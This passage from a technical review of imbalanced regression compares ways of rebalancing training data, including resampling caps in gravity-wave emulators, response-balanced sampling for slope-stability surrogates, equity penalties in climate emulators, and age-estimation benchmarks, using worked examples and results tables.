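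### Sorting columns by wind range

Yang and Gerber, in *Overcoming Set Imbalance in Data-Driven Parameterization* (2026), studied a simpler formula in an idealised climate model. In this formula, the strength of the waves at their source depends only on latitude, so there are no columns without waves to filter out. They first checked whether the emulator's errors differed between locations or seasons and found no important differences, so balancing the data by geography would have had little purpose.

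The difficult cases were wind profiles in which the drag at one height depended on winds far below it. In this formula, a wave tends to break near the height where the wind speed equals the wave's speed, so the drag at a given height usually depends on the wind nearby. The network learned this well. In some columns, however, strong changes in the wind lower down have already removed many of the waves. In others, the waves never reach a height where the wind matches their speed, and the formula deposits their momentum near the top of the model.

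After much trial and error, Yang and Gerber found a simple measure that picks out many of these cases:

wind range = highest wind speed in the column − lowest wind speed in the column

Here the wind is the east–west component, with westward winds counted as negative. The measure reduces 83 inputs to a single number. Columns with a range between 100 and 200 metres per second make up 12.4 percent of the data, and those above 200 make up about 0.0065 percent. (Another passage in the paper gives 0.00055 percent, but only the larger figure fits the table of resampled shares.)

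Before rebalancing, the emulator's errors grew steeply with the wind range. The table shows results for the larger version of WaveNet, an existing network design.

| Wind range (m/s) | Columns with an error below 5 m/s per day |
|---|---|
| 50 | over 90% |
| 100 | 85% |
| 150 | 70% |
| 200 | 30% |

At a wind range of 200, one column in ten had an error above 28 metres per second per day. The increase in error is partly due to the larger drag in such columns, but errors relative to the size of the drag were also high at wind ranges above about 175. Relative errors were high at low wind ranges too, where both the drag and the absolute errors are small.

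High-range columns are rare and also follow more complicated relationships, so their rarity cannot explain all of the error. The network's design also affected the error. WaveNet has a separate branch for each height, and the branches do not exchange information. Yang and Gerber also built an encoder-dense-decoder network, which compresses the whole column, processes it as a unit and expands it again. This network had smaller errors than a WaveNet with about the same number of parameters, and changing the design made more difference than doubling the number of parameters from about 350,000 to 700,000.

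### Partial equalising with a repeat cap

Ammar and colleagues equalised their salinity data completely. Yang and Gerber expected complete equalising to do more harm than good on their long-tailed data, so they devised a way to go only part of the distance. They divide the wind range into N bins of equal width. If a bin holds a share h of the data, its new share is

(1 − t) h + t / N

where t runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (equal shares). Dividing the new share by the old one gives the repeat rate, the average number of times each example in the bin appears in one pass through the data:

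r = (1 − t) + t / (N h)

With 100 bins, an equal share would be 1 percent. If t = 0.05, a bin that holds 0.01 percent of the data has a repeat rate of

r = 0.95 + 0.05 × (0.01 / 0.0001) = 5.95

Each pass therefore includes every example in the bin five times, and a sixth time with probability 0.95. This raises the bin's share to only about 0.06 percent.

In nearly empty bins, the repeat rate becomes very large even when t is small, so Yang and Gerber cap it at 100 in their experiments. The table gives repeat rates for three example bins, with the uncapped values in brackets.

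| Share of data in the bin | t = 0.05 | t = 0.20 | t = 0.60 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 0.01% | 5.95 | 20.8 | 60.4 | 100 |
| 0.0001% | 100 (501) | 100 (2,001) | 100 (6,000) | 100 (10,000) |

The cap determines which part of the tail gains most. At t = 0.60 with a cap of 100, columns with a wind range of 100 to 200 rise from 12.4 to 33.0 percent of the training data, and those above 200 reach 0.73 percent. Raising the cap to 500 barely changes the share of columns between 100 and 200, at 33.3 percent, but increases the share above 200 almost fivefold, to 3.45 percent. The drawback of the higher cap is that the extra repeats go almost entirely to a few extreme columns. A cap of 10 is too restrictive, because it also limits repeats of the moderately rare columns that Yang and Gerber wanted to improve.

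Coarser bins act much like a cap because they group the rarest examples with more common ones. Yang and Gerber describe the approach of Sun and colleagues as effectively t = 1 with only 20 bins.

### Gains in the tail and one case of overfitting

Yang and Gerber tested two sizes of each network design with six values of t between 0.05 and 0.60. They applied the repeat rates in two ways, either by repeating and dropping examples or by using the rates as weights in the loss. They had already tuned all four networks extensively, including penalties on the parameters to limit overfitting, so that any improvement from rebalancing would not come from fixing a badly trained baseline.

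Accuracy in common conditions, with a wind range of roughly 10 to 100, hardly changed in any of the experiments. For wind ranges between 100 and 200, errors fell modestly for most values of t in both WaveNets and the smaller encoder-dense-decoder network. Equalising did more harm in the salinity experiment, probably because the noisy inputs there meant that one prediction had to serve different regimes.

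The larger encoder-dense-decoder network had the lowest errors before rebalancing. Above a wind range of 125, repetition sharply reduced its errors on the training data but raised them above the baseline on validation data. The validation errors grew as t increased. Repeating columns adds no new information, and the network had apparently learned accidental details of the repeated ones.

The same network did not overfit in this way with a weighted loss. For some values of t, its tail errors fell by similar amounts on the training and validation data. But the validation improvements were slight and appeared only at t = 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60, not at the three values in between. Repeating an example and weighting it have the same average effect on the loss, so the difference must come from details such as the size and order of the training steps, or from chance.

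Yang and Gerber found no general advantage for the weighted loss, since the two methods performed about equally well in the other three networks. They also did not find a best value of t. The erratic pattern suggests that random variation between training runs accounts for some of the smaller differences. They recommend testing more values of t and studying how sensitive the results are to the training procedure.

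They suspect that WaveNet benefited from rebalancing because it was still underfitting the tail, whereas the larger encoder-dense-decoder network had little left to learn there except noise. This agrees with the theory of training and suggests comparing a rare regime's errors on training data and new data before rebalancing. If the errors are much larger on new data, extra weight is more likely to worsen the fit than to improve it.

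### Subtracting the bias after training

Yang and Gerber also corrected the bias without changing the training. They calculated the mean error in each wind-range bin, separately for every height, and subtracted it from later predictions in the same bin. The mean error over all the data was close to zero, but individual bins could have substantial biases.

This method avoids the main drawback of rebalancing, because correcting one bin does not change the predictions in any other. The bins must be based on a variable that is known at prediction time. The wind range qualifies because it can be computed from the inputs. A salinity regressor could not use bins of true salinity, because that is the value it has to estimate.

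The correction removes only the average error of a bin. Suppose half the columns in a bin have predictions 6 units too high and the other half 2 units too low. The mean error is +2, and subtracting it leaves errors of +4 and −4. The bin is unbiased on average, but both halves are still badly predicted, and the predictions for the second half are worse than before. Only a better sorting variable or a better model can separate the two kinds of column.

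Corrections for rare bins are also imprecise, because each one averages only a few errors. Yang and Gerber identify generalisation as the main source of error, because the biases in the training set may not match those in new data. The mismatch would be worst for an overfitted network, which can have almost no bias on its training examples but a large bias on new cases. Calculating the correction from held-out data would avoid the problem caused by overfitting, but would leave fewer rare examples for training.

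### Back in the climate model

Sun and colleagues tested their emulators only on stored data, while Yang and Gerber also ran theirs inside the climate model in place of the original formula. This is a harder test because errors in the drag change the simulated winds, which become the emulator's next inputs and may drift into conditions absent from its training data.

They ran the model for 40 years with each emulator and examined the quasi-biennial oscillation, a regular reversal of high-altitude tropical winds driven largely by gravity waves. A full cycle takes about 28 months in the real atmosphere, but it took 35 months in this model with the original formula because the developers had tuned the model for the northern hemisphere instead. The table shows the mean period and its standard error with the smaller encoder-dense-decoder network, which had gained the most from rebalancing.

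| Source of the drag | Period (months) |
|---|---|
| Original formula | 35.0 ± 2.5 |
| Emulator, no rebalancing | 38.4 ± 6.6 |
| Emulator, bias subtracted | 37.0 ± 7.7 |
| Repeated examples, t = 0.05 | 37.0 ± 3.0 |
| Repeated examples, bias subtracted | 38.1 ± 3.7 |
| Weighted loss, t = 0.05 | 39.7 ± 9.0 |
| Weighted loss, bias subtracted | 36.4 ± 5.5 |

All the emulators ran stably in the model and produced a realistic climate. Four of the five modified versions came closer to the original formula than the unmodified emulator did, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The best version shortened the period by 2.0 months, and the standard error of that difference is about 8.6 months if the two runs are independent. Yang and Gerber note that a longer simulation might reveal an effect, but that an improvement that takes a century to detect would have modest use.

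They suggest that errors in high-range columns may not matter much for the oscillation, or that rebalancing may not have reduced them enough. The oscillation is also a noisy measure for comparing individual networks. Mansfield and Sheshadri (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification of a machine learning subgrid-scale parameterization*, coupled an ensemble of networks that emulate a gravity-wave formula to a climate model. They found that uncertainty in the networks' parameters dominated the statistics of the oscillation but had much less effect on the winter winds around the poles. A fair test of rebalancing would therefore probably need several networks of each kind.

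### Too little weight or too little coverage

Yang and Gerber suggest that the wind range may be too crude a measure, which would partly explain why the improvements were modest even before coupling. Perhaps no single variable can capture the imbalance in these data. Their method could use several variables, but the amount of data it needs would grow rapidly with each one.

The second, more fundamental reason is that rebalancing only changes how much influence the existing data has, and that data may not contain what the network needs to learn about the tail. Yang and Gerber suspect that the high-range columns do not cover the full variety of conditions that can occur there. If so, repeating them cannot fill the gaps and leads to overfitting instead. The columns may also be less varied than their number suggests. Sun and colleagues found strong correlations between columns three hours apart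 at the same place, so a thousand rare columns could come from only a few separate weather events.

Researchers training an emulator can get around this shortage because the formula it imitates can calculate the drag for any inputs. Sun and colleagues suggest producing more mountain-wave examples by running that formula without the rest of the climate model. Yang and Gerber point to rare-event sampling, which uses methods that steer simulations toward unusual conditions. Both approaches would add new examples instead of repeating old ones.

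### From formulas to resolved waves

Newer networks learn from the waves themselves instead of imitating a formula. Haslauer and colleagues extracted waves from a detailed reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. They then trained networks to predict the momentum the waves carry, given conditions averaged over grid cells about 300 kilometres wide. R-squared ranged from 0.56 to 0.72, depending on the wavelengths and the type of terrain. Training on less than a full year of data made the predictions substantially worse.

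This approach loses the main simplification of the emulator experiments, because conditions averaged over such a large area probably do not fully determine the small waves within it. The same inputs can therefore occur with both strong and weak waves. Extra weight on strong waves would then raise the prediction for all columns with those inputs, including those where the waves are weak. Rebalancing did little harm in Yang and Gerber's experiment, but it may do more in these networks.

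Adding better data also seems to help here. In *Offline performance of a nonlocal deep learning parameterization*, Gupta, Sheshadri and colleagues (2025) trained three networks on global wave data, then continued training on output from a climate model with a 1.4-kilometre grid. The second step improved predictions around the quasi-biennial oscillation and the spring breakdown of the Antarctic winds. Chrobak reports that the team has since connected its network to a major climate model.

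A network can fit strong waves better than weak ones. In *Finetuning AI foundation models to develop subgrid-scale parameterizations*, Gupta, Sheshadri and colleagues (2025) adapted a large pretrained weather model to the same task. The adapted model predicted strong wave events accurately but small values poorly. Squared error can produce this pattern, because an error of 50 percent in a value of 1 adds only 0.25 to the loss, while an error of 10 percent in a value of 20 adds 4. This may also explain the high relative errors that Yang and Gerber found in columns with a low wind range.

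## Experiments that count gains and losses across regimes

Equalising the salinity data moved errors from one region to another, while the wave emulators improved in the tail with almost no loss of accuracy elsewhere. To tell whether rebalancing reduces errors or only moves them, researchers have to measure the error in every regime. They also have to hold the amount of training data fixed, because a larger training set usually lowers most errors, whichever examples it adds. Teodoru and colleagues point out in *Response-balanced sampling relocates rather than improves accuracy in slope-stability surrogates* that the developers of one earlier method for choosing simulations compared a model trained on 5,410 simulations with one trained on 300.

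### 600 simulations, spent in two ways

Teodoru and colleagues studied models that predict a slope's factor of safety, the factor by which the soil's strength would have to fall before the slope began to fail. A slope with a factor of 1 is about to fail, and higher values are safer. Nobody can measure it in the field, so every training example requires a simulation. The slopes were deliberately simple, each with one type of soil and no groundwater. The models' inputs were the slope's height and angle and the soil's weight, cohesion and friction angle.

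They began with 300 simulations chosen by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads points evenly over the range of each input. They then spent 300 more in one of two ways. The baseline was a second Latin hypercube sample. The alternative, response-balanced sampling, aimed for an even spread of the factor of safety itself:

1. Train a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on the first 300 simulations.
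2. Use it to predict the factor of safety of 200,000 candidate slopes, which costs no simulations.
3. Sort the candidates into 15 bins between 0.5 and 6, equally wide on a logarithmic scale.
4. Give each new simulation to the bin that holds the fewest points so far.

This procedure assigned 104 of the 300 new simulations to the three lowest bins. The bin from 1.14 to 1.35 already held 37 points and received only one more.

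Teodoru and colleagues repeated both methods five times, keeping the same first 300 points and redrawing the added ones. They trained random forests and gradient boosting models on each set. Gradient boosting adds up many small trees, each of which corrects the errors of the previous ones. One test set of 300 slopes followed the natural distribution of the simulations, and another of 150 was spread evenly over the predicted factor of safety. They measured error on the logarithm of the factor, where 0.10 means an error of roughly 10 percent.

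### More accurate below 1, less accurate above it

The table gives the baseline error in two neighbouring zones and the change under response-balanced sampling, with 95 percent intervals.

| Model, test set | Baseline, 0.5 to 1 | Change, 0.5 to 1 | Baseline, 1 to 2 | Change, 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, natural | 0.150 | −0.052 (−0.070 to −0.034) | 0.082 | +0.012 (+0.002 to +0.022) |
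| Random forest, even | 0.138 | −0.036 (−0.055 to −0.017) | 0.076 | +0.016 (+0.007 to +0.025) |
| Gradient boosting, natural | 0.062 | −0.011 (−0.023 to +0.002) | 0.044 | +0.016 (+0.009 to +0.023) |
| Gradient boosting, even | 0.060 | −0.020 (−0.045 to +0.004) | 0.048 | +0.004 (−0.011 to +0.020) |

In all four rows, the error fell in the rare zone below 1 and rose in the zone above it. Five of the eight intervals exclude zero. For random forests on the natural test set, the typical error fell from about 15 percent to 10 percent in the rare zone and rose from about 8 percent to 9 percent in the zone above it.

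The gain is much larger than the loss, but the neighbouring zone holds about three times as many slopes. Weighting the squared errors by the number of slopes gives a drop of only about 0.008 for the two zones together. Teodoru and colleagues chose this combined range, from 0.5 to 2, as their main test because it covers the slopes on which engineers must make decisions. In three of the four combinations of model and test set, the error in this range fell by 0.004 to 0.009, with intervals that included zero. In the fourth, gradient boosting on the natural test set, it rose by 0.009 (interval 0.002 to 0.016). Response-balanced sampling therefore did not demonstrably reduce error in this range.

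The starting distribution explains why. Within the range from 0.5 to 6, Latin hypercube sampling put 11 to 12 percent of the points below 1, compared with 28 percent for an even spread. It put 35 to 37 percent between 1 and 2, more than an even spread would. Evening out the data therefore took simulations away from the slopes where engineers most need accuracy. Teodoru and colleagues recommend checking for this in advance by comparing the existing distribution with both the planned one and the range of intended use. The check needs only the first 300 simulations.

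Accuracy largely followed the number of nearby training points. On the natural test set, 11 bins had enough test slopes for a comparison. For random forests, the error fell in every bin that gained training points and rose in every bin that lost them. Gradient boosting showed the same pattern in 10 of the 11 bins. The pattern was much weaker on the even test set, where only six bins had enough slopes.

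### Choosing with perfect knowledge

The random forest sorted some candidates incorrectly, so their simulations landed outside the intended bin. To test whether better sorting would have improved the results, Teodoru and colleagues simulated 22,000 further slopes and selected 300 of them by their true factor of safety. This "oracle" selection matches the planned distribution exactly, but it is useless in practice because it requires 22,000 simulations to select 300.

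With random forests, the oracle lowered the error over the decision range by 0.015 (0.003 to 0.027) on the natural test set and by 0.013 (0.003 to 0.024) on the even test set. With gradient boosting, both intervals included zero. In three of the four combinations, the oracle still made predictions less accurate in the upper zone and more accurate in the lower one. Teodoru and colleagues also compared the oracle with selection by predicted values from the same 22,000 slopes. Every interval for the difference included zero, so it is unclear whether the sorting mistakes mattered.

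Another variant retrained the random forest after every 100 new simulations. Its error was lower in an exploratory run, 0.095 against 0.119, but the advantage did not reappear in the five repetitions, so differences of this size between single training sets are weak evidence.

All these models are tree ensembles, so the results apply to neural regressors only by analogy. A decision tree predicts from the training examples that fall in the same small region of the inputs, so its accuracy depends closely on how densely the data cover that region. A neural network shares parameters across regions and might lose less accuracy when examples are removed from some of them. Teodoru and colleagues did not test this.

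### A penalty for unequal errors

Yik and Silva (2024), in *Enforcing Equity in Neural Climate Emulators*, observed an exchange in neural networks without changing the training data. Their networks imitated a climate model, predicting either surface air temperature or the daily temperature range (the difference between a day's highest and lowest temperatures) from maps of greenhouse gases and other pollutants. They divided the world's land into five regions of equal size according to the Human Development Index, a composite measure of a country's development. They then trained the networks with the loss

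L = α P + (1 − α) MSE, where P = σ_R / m

Here MSE is the mean squared error over the whole globe, m is the average of the five regional mean squared errors, and σ_R is their standard deviation. The penalty P is zero when all five regions have the same error, and α sets its importance.

Yik and Silva tried eight values of α from 0 to 1, half of them no larger than 0.1, and trained 15 networks for each value and each target. They tested the networks on the years 2080–2100 of an emissions scenario they had kept out of training. As α increased, the regional errors became more equal and the overall error rose almost steadily. For the daily temperature range, α = 0.1 reduced the penalty by 32 percent but raised the overall error by 8 percent. At α = 0.25, the error fell over the Tibetan plateau and southeast Asia, where the unpenalised networks had done badly, and rose in other parts of the world.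 For surface temperature, the best trade-off was at an α between 0.25 and 0.5.

The penalty works like a set of weights that depend on the current errors. If e_i is the mean squared error in region i and there are n regions, then

∂P/∂e_i = (e_i − m) / (n m σ_R) − σ_R / (n m²)

This derivative is positive only for regions with errors well above the average. Suppose four regions have an error of 1 and the fifth has an error of 2. The derivative is +0.28 for the fifth region and −0.14 for each of the others. Ignoring the ocean, the fifth region gets 1.25 times the weight of each other region at α = 0.1, and almost eight times the weight at α = 0.5. Above about α = 0.59, the weights of the four better regions become negative, so the loss falls when their predictions get worse.

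A lower penalty therefore does not prove that predictions improved in any region. In this example, P would fall to zero if the error in the four better regions rose to 2, with no improvement in the fifth. The regional errors have to be checked separately. In Yik and Silva's networks, they fell in poorly predicted regions and rose in well predicted ones.

For some small values of α, both the overall error and the penalty were slightly lower than in networks trained without the penalty. The penalty covers only land, so the networks could have improved there by fitting the ocean less well, but the error over the ocean did not rise for the daily temperature range. A plausible explanation is that the unpenalised networks had not reached their best fit, so the error could fall in one region without rising in another. The values of α that produced this effect differed between the two targets, so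 chance may also have contributed.

### Group size and group error

Changing the number of examples in each group has a more predictable effect than a penalty. Rolf and colleagues used their formula for the expected loss in a group, given earlier, to work out the best composition for a training set of fixed size. In that formula, a group's own n_g examples lower its loss through the term σ_g² n_g^(−p). If γ_g is the group's share of the population and the exponents are the same for all groups, the overall loss is lowest when each group's share of the training set is proportional to

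(γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p + 1))

The power is less than 1, which narrows the gap between large and small groups. If σ_g is the same for all groups, the smallest groups should therefore supply more than their natural share of the training data, even when only the overall average matters.

For example, suppose a rare group makes up 10 percent of the population, p = 0.5 and σ_g = 1 for both groups. The table shows only this term of the loss.

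| Training examples (rare / common) | Loss, rare | Loss, common | Average at natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 900 | 0.100 | 0.033 | 0.040 |
| 188 / 812 | 0.073 | 0.035 | 0.039 |
| 500 / 500 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 500 / 900 | 0.045 | 0.033 | 0.034 |

Moving 88 examples from the common group to the rare one lowers the rare loss by 27 percent and raises the common loss by only 5 percent, because the common group is close to saturated. Adding one example to its 900 lowers its loss only a twenty-seventh as much as adding one to the rare group's 100 lowers the rare loss. Equalizing the groups at 500 examples each raises the common loss by 34 percent and leaves the overall average loss higher than at the start. Collecting 400 new rare examples instead gives the same rare loss without raising the common loss, but it costs money.

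Rolf and colleagues varied one group's share of the training data in five tasks, most of them classification, while keeping the total amount of data fixed. The overall loss hardly changed across a wide middle range of shares, but the losses of the individual groups changed considerably. In one task, a neural network classified pictures from two groups, animals and vehicles, by whether the subject moves by air or on land. The overall loss rose sharply only when animals made up less than 10 percent or more than 80 percent of the training pictures.

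The fitted constants varied widely between tasks. In the picture task, examples from one group barely improved predictions for the other. Doubling the number of animal pictures would cut the loss on animals by about 28 percent. For predicting the star ratings of book reviews, the total number of reviews mattered more than the number from the same genre. Rolf and colleagues warn that quite different constants can fit the same results, so the formula describes broad trends better than it predicts exact values.

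### Reweighting compared with collecting data

In the two image tasks, Rolf and colleagues compared ordinary training with two ways of giving small groups more influence. One was importance sampling, which draws examples from each group in proportion to its share of the population, and the other was minimising the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. Both helped most when a group was nearly absent from the training set, and the second was more effective. But neither helped as much as a well-composed training set, and their advantage over ordinary training shrank when they were used with one. In the other three tasks, importance weighting had little effect on random forests and increased the loss of the book-rating model, a simple logistic regression.

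*A numerical study into neural network surrogate model performance for uncertainty propagation* (Wade and Teferra, 2026) makes a similar comparison for a neural regressor. The network predicts the temperature at every point of a flat surface with a randomly varying heat source. Most surfaces peak not far above 700 kelvin, but a few exceed 1,000. The loss measures how badly the predicted temperatures violate the heat equation, so training needs samples of the heat source but no precomputed temperatures.

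The hottest samples had the largest errors. Wade and Teferra therefore gave more weight to samples with unusual loss values, which were mostly the hottest ones. They measured the largest error, in kelvin, at any point in any sample.

| Training samples | Weights | Worst training error | Worst test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Equal | 16.1 | 76.6 |
| 200 | Adaptive | 7.0 | 96.7 |
| 400 | Equal | 17.9 | 29.5 |
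| 400 | Adaptive | 12.7 | 56.7 |

The weights improved the fit to the training samples but worsened it on new ones. Doubling the number of samples left the worst training error almost unchanged and cut the worst test error by 62 percent. The largest test errors occurred where the predicted peak was hotter than any predicted for the training set. Weights cannot add such cases to the training set, but a larger random sample is more likely to include them. A worst error depends on a single sample, so the exact figures are less reliable than the direction of the changes, which was the same for both sample sizes.

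Weights did help in one variant of the experiment. Wade and Teferra made the heat source more irregular and checked the heat equation at only 316 points per sample instead of about 2,600. Without weights, the worst training error levelled off near 40 kelvin. With weights, it fell below 10 kelvin, and the worst test error dropped from 90 to 64 kelvin. The unweighted network had fitted even its own training samples badly, so there was still training error for the weights to reduce. Yang and Gerber similarly found that rebalancing helped networks that were still underfitting the tail but led to overfitting in one that was not.

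A moderate weight can avoid some of the overfitting. *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts* (2026) examines regressors that predict a whole curve or field as a sum of patterns, some of which contribute much more than others. Weighting all patterns equally greatly reduced the training error of the small ones, but they overfitted so badly that their test error barely improved. Increasing the emphasis on large patterns made all the others worse. An intermediate weighting gave the lowest test error. Although the patterns are parts of the output rather than groups of cases, the network has to divide its accuracy between them similarly.

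If collecting data is the better remedy, the next decision is how much to collect from each group. Rolf and colleagues fitted their formula to a pilot sample of 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres and used it to choose the mix for a larger sample. On average, this mix gave the worse-off genre a lower loss than equal or natural shares did, without increasing the overall loss. But across ten pilot samples, the recommended share of one genre in a new set of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost zero to 82 percent.

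More data can also make a model worse if it comes from the wrong source. In a collection of skin images, 7,401 of the 16,965 training images came from a single study that contained only benign lesions. Removing them helped the model separate malignant from benign lesions in images from the other studies, raising its score from 0.890 to 0.905, where 1 is perfect.

### When a gain costs nothing

The slope models and the climate emulators lost accuracy for different reasons. In the slope study, the common zone lost training examples, which leaves even a model with unlimited capacity less to learn from. The loss is small only if the common regime is saturated. Yik and Silva's networks kept all their data, so any loss came from how the penalty changed the fit. If its inputs distinguish the regimes, a network with spare capacity can be trained with extra weight on a rare regime without losing accuracy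 elsewhere, as the wave emulators mostly were.

For some groups, a network's accuracy hardly depends on their share of the training data. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned neural classifiers on 11 mixes of each pair of groups, varying one group's share from 0 to 100 percent while keeping the total number of examples fixed. A network that detected fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays was equally accurate for older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any of them. But a skin-lesion network was almost 10 percent less accurate on images from one source when it was fine-tuned without any from that source.

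The best predictor of which groups would benefit was the distance between the two groups in the network's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes just before its final output. Neither rarity nor poor initial accuracy predicted this. Alloula and colleagues illustrated the finding with handwritten digits that a network had to classify as odd or even. Red and green digits overlapped in the representation, so training on one colour was enough for both. High and low digits lay further apart, and accuracy on either group fell sharply as its share of the data decreased.

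They also proved a limit for networks in which only the last layer changes. If the total variation distance between two groups' representations is at most ε within each true class, changing the mix can alter a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. Training a network to bring the groups' representations closer together made it less sensitive to the mix. Separation and sensitivity were also correlated in networks trained from scratch, although the correlation ranged from 0.33 to 0.93.

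These are classification results, but the reasoning probably extends to regressors. If a network represents a rare regime in almost the same way as a common one, and the same relationship holds in both, the network already learns most of what it needs from the common examples. Rebalancing would then have little effect on the error in either regime. The possible gains and losses are both larger when the network represents the regimes very differently.

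Noise also limits what extra weight can achieve. *Reweighting Improves Conditional Risk Bounds* (2025) proves that, in regression, suitable weights can give better error guarantees than ordinary training in the parts of the input range where the true values have little random scatter. The result does not establish this advantage for a rare regime whose true values are very noisy.

Better training data for one region can improve a model's predictions there without making them worse elsewhere. In *Bridging short- and medium-range weather forecasting with machine learning*, Smith, Pope and colleagues (2026) trained a global neural weather model on detailed regional data for the United States and standard data everywhere else. They compared it with a nearly identical model trained only on the standard data. Over the United States, the first model's 78-hour wind forecasts were about as accurate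 as the second model's 24-hour forecasts. Over Europe, where both models were trained on the same standard data, their errors were statistically indistinguishable.

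## Benchmark comparisons of methods for rare targets and rare groups

A benchmark is a public dataset with a fixed test that lets research groups compare methods on the same task. The best-known benchmarks for rare targets ask a network to estimate a person's age from a photograph. A photograph does not fully determine age, so weights based on the true age can change even the ideal fit, as they can for satellite salinity.

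### Formulas for rare target values

Steininger, Kobs and colleagues (2021), in *Density-based weighting for imbalanced regression*, proposed a weighting formula called DenseWeight. They estimate the density of the true values in the training set and rescale it to p′(y), which runs from 0 at the rarest value to 1 at the most common. The weight is

w(y) = max(1 − α p′(y), ε) / m

Here α sets the strength of the weighting, and at α = 0 all examples count equally. The small positive number ε keeps every weight above zero. Dividing by m, the average of the numerator over the training set, makes the mean weight 1.

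Unlike inverse frequencies, these weights cannot grow without limit. If the true values are Gaussian and α = 1, a value two standard deviations from the mean gets a weight of about 3.0, and one three standard deviations away gets about 3.4. Inverse-density weights for the same two values would differ by a factor of 12. DenseWeight is therefore stable, but it hardly distinguishes rare values from extremely rare ones. Steininger and colleagues found that DenseWeight usually beat SMOGN, a method that creates artificial rare examples. They give no general rule for α because the best setting depends on how much rare cases matter to the user.

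Yang and colleagues based their weights on a smoothed density:

p̃(y′) = ∫ k(y, y′) p(y) dy

The kernel k gives nearby target values more influence than distant ones. Suppose two ages have four photographs each, but the first lies between ages with 100 photographs each and the second between ages with four each. With kernel weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, their smoothed counts are 52 and 4. Weighting by the inverse of these counts gives the second age 13 times the weight of the first. Yang and colleagues often used the square root of the inverse, which reduces the ratio to 3.6.

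Their second method, feature smoothing, works on the network's internal representation, or features. In a network trained on web photographs, the features for age 30 resembled those for age 1 more than those for age 17, apparently because the training set had so few small children. For each age bin b, Yang and colleagues calculate the mean μ_b and covariance Σ_b of the features, smooth both across neighbouring bins, and adjust each feature vector z:

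z̃ = Σ̃_b^(1/2) Σ_b^(−1/2) (z − μ_b) + μ̃_b

This replaces the bin's own mean and spread with those of its neighbourhood. The step needs the true age, so it applies only during training.

Balanced MSE, which Ren, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes the loss itself. It assumes that in balanced data the true values would scatter around the prediction f with a Gaussian spread σ. In the real training data, common values occur more often than that, in proportion to their density p(y). The loss corrects for the difference:

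(y − f)² / (2σ²) + log ∫ p(y′) exp(−(y′ − f)² / (2σ²)) dy′

The first term is the ordinary squared error. The second is largest when the prediction lies among common values, so it pushes predictions away from those values and counteracts shrinkage.

In the earlier example with a signal spread of 1 and a noise spread of 0.5, ordinary training gives a slope of 0.80. Minimising the expected Balanced MSE gives a slope of 0.80 × (1 + σ²), which equals 1 when σ matches the noise spread of 0.5. This removes the bias at every true value but raises the mean squared error on the natural distribution from 0.20 to 0.25. If σ is wrongly set to 1, the slope is 1.6, so the method depends on a good estimate of σ.

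### Errors in the many, medium and few ranges

Yang and colleagues built five benchmarks. IMDB-WIKI-DIR has 191,500 training photographs labeled with ages, and AgeDB-DIR has 12,200. The other three involve predicting the similarity of two sentences, the depth of each pixel in pictures of rooms, and a health score from overnight sleep recordings. The training sets keep their natural imbalance, while the test sets are roughly balanced across target values.

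They divide the target values into bins, which are one year wide for age. Bins with more than 100 training examples form the "many" range, those with 20 to 100 form the "medium" range, and those with fewer than 20 form the "few" range. The table gives the mean absolute error in years.

| Dataset and method | All | Many | Medium | Few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-WIKI, plain training | 8.06 | 7.23 | 15.12 | 26.33 |
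| IMDB-WIKI, square-root weights | 7.87 | 7.24 | 12.44 | 22.76 |
| IMDB-WIKI, weights and both kinds of smoothing | 7.78 | 7.20 | 12.61 | 22.19 |
| AgeDB, plain training | 7.77 | 6.62 | 9.55 | 13.67 |
| AgeDB, square-root weights | 7.81 | 7.16 | 8.80 | 11.20 |
| AgeDB, weights and both kinds of smoothing | 7.55 | 7.01 | 8.24 | 10.79 |

Most of the drop in few-range error came from the simple weights, which account for 3.6 of the 4.1 years on IMDB-WIKI and 2.5 of the 2.9 years on AgeDB. Many-range error did not rise on IMDB-WIKI but rose by about half a year on AgeDB, and smoothing reversed some of that increase. Even with all three techniques, the few-range error on IMDB-WIKI was three times the many-range error.

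The other benchmarks gave mixed results. Label and feature smoothing cut the few-range root mean square error for depth from 2.12 to 1.88 metres but raised the many-range error from 0.59 to 0.67 metres. Inverse-frequency weights with smoothing lowered the health score error in all three ranges. Smoothing mattered most for sentence similarity, where inverse-frequency weights alone increased the overall error and adding smoothing brought it below its original level.

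Smoothing also helped at ages with no training examples. Yang and colleagues removed certain ages from the IMDB-WIKI training set and tested on those ages. For gaps inside the remaining age range, smoothing reduced the error from 16.1 to 13.7 years. Beyond the ends of the range, it reduced the error only from 18.2 to 17.0 years.

### Larger models and better rewards

The strongest age-estimation results of 2026 come from large pretrained models. Du, Song and Li (2026), in *Injecting Distributional Awareness into MLLMs via Reinforcement Learning for Deep Imbalanced Regression*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes in images and text and writes its answer as text. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Their reward is the concordance correlation coefficient between a batch of predictions q and the true values y:

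CCC = 2 Cov(q, y) / (Var(q) + Var(y) + (mean(q) − mean(y))²)

If every prediction lies halfway between the true value and the mean, the ordinary correlation is still 1 but the CCC falls to 0.8, so the reward directly discourages shrinking predictions toward the mean. The table compares the 7-billion-parameter version to plain training and to ConR, an earlier method that separates the features of photographs whose ages the network confuses.

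| Method | AgeDB, many | AgeDB, few | IMDB-WIKI, many | IMDB-WIKI, few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 6.62 | 13.67 | 7.23 | 26.33 |
| ConR | 6.32 | 9.21 | 6.69 | 21.53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, ordinary fine-tuning | 5.35 | 6.98 | 6.11 | 20.44 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, CCC reward | 5.27 | 5.69 | 5.95 | 19.94 |

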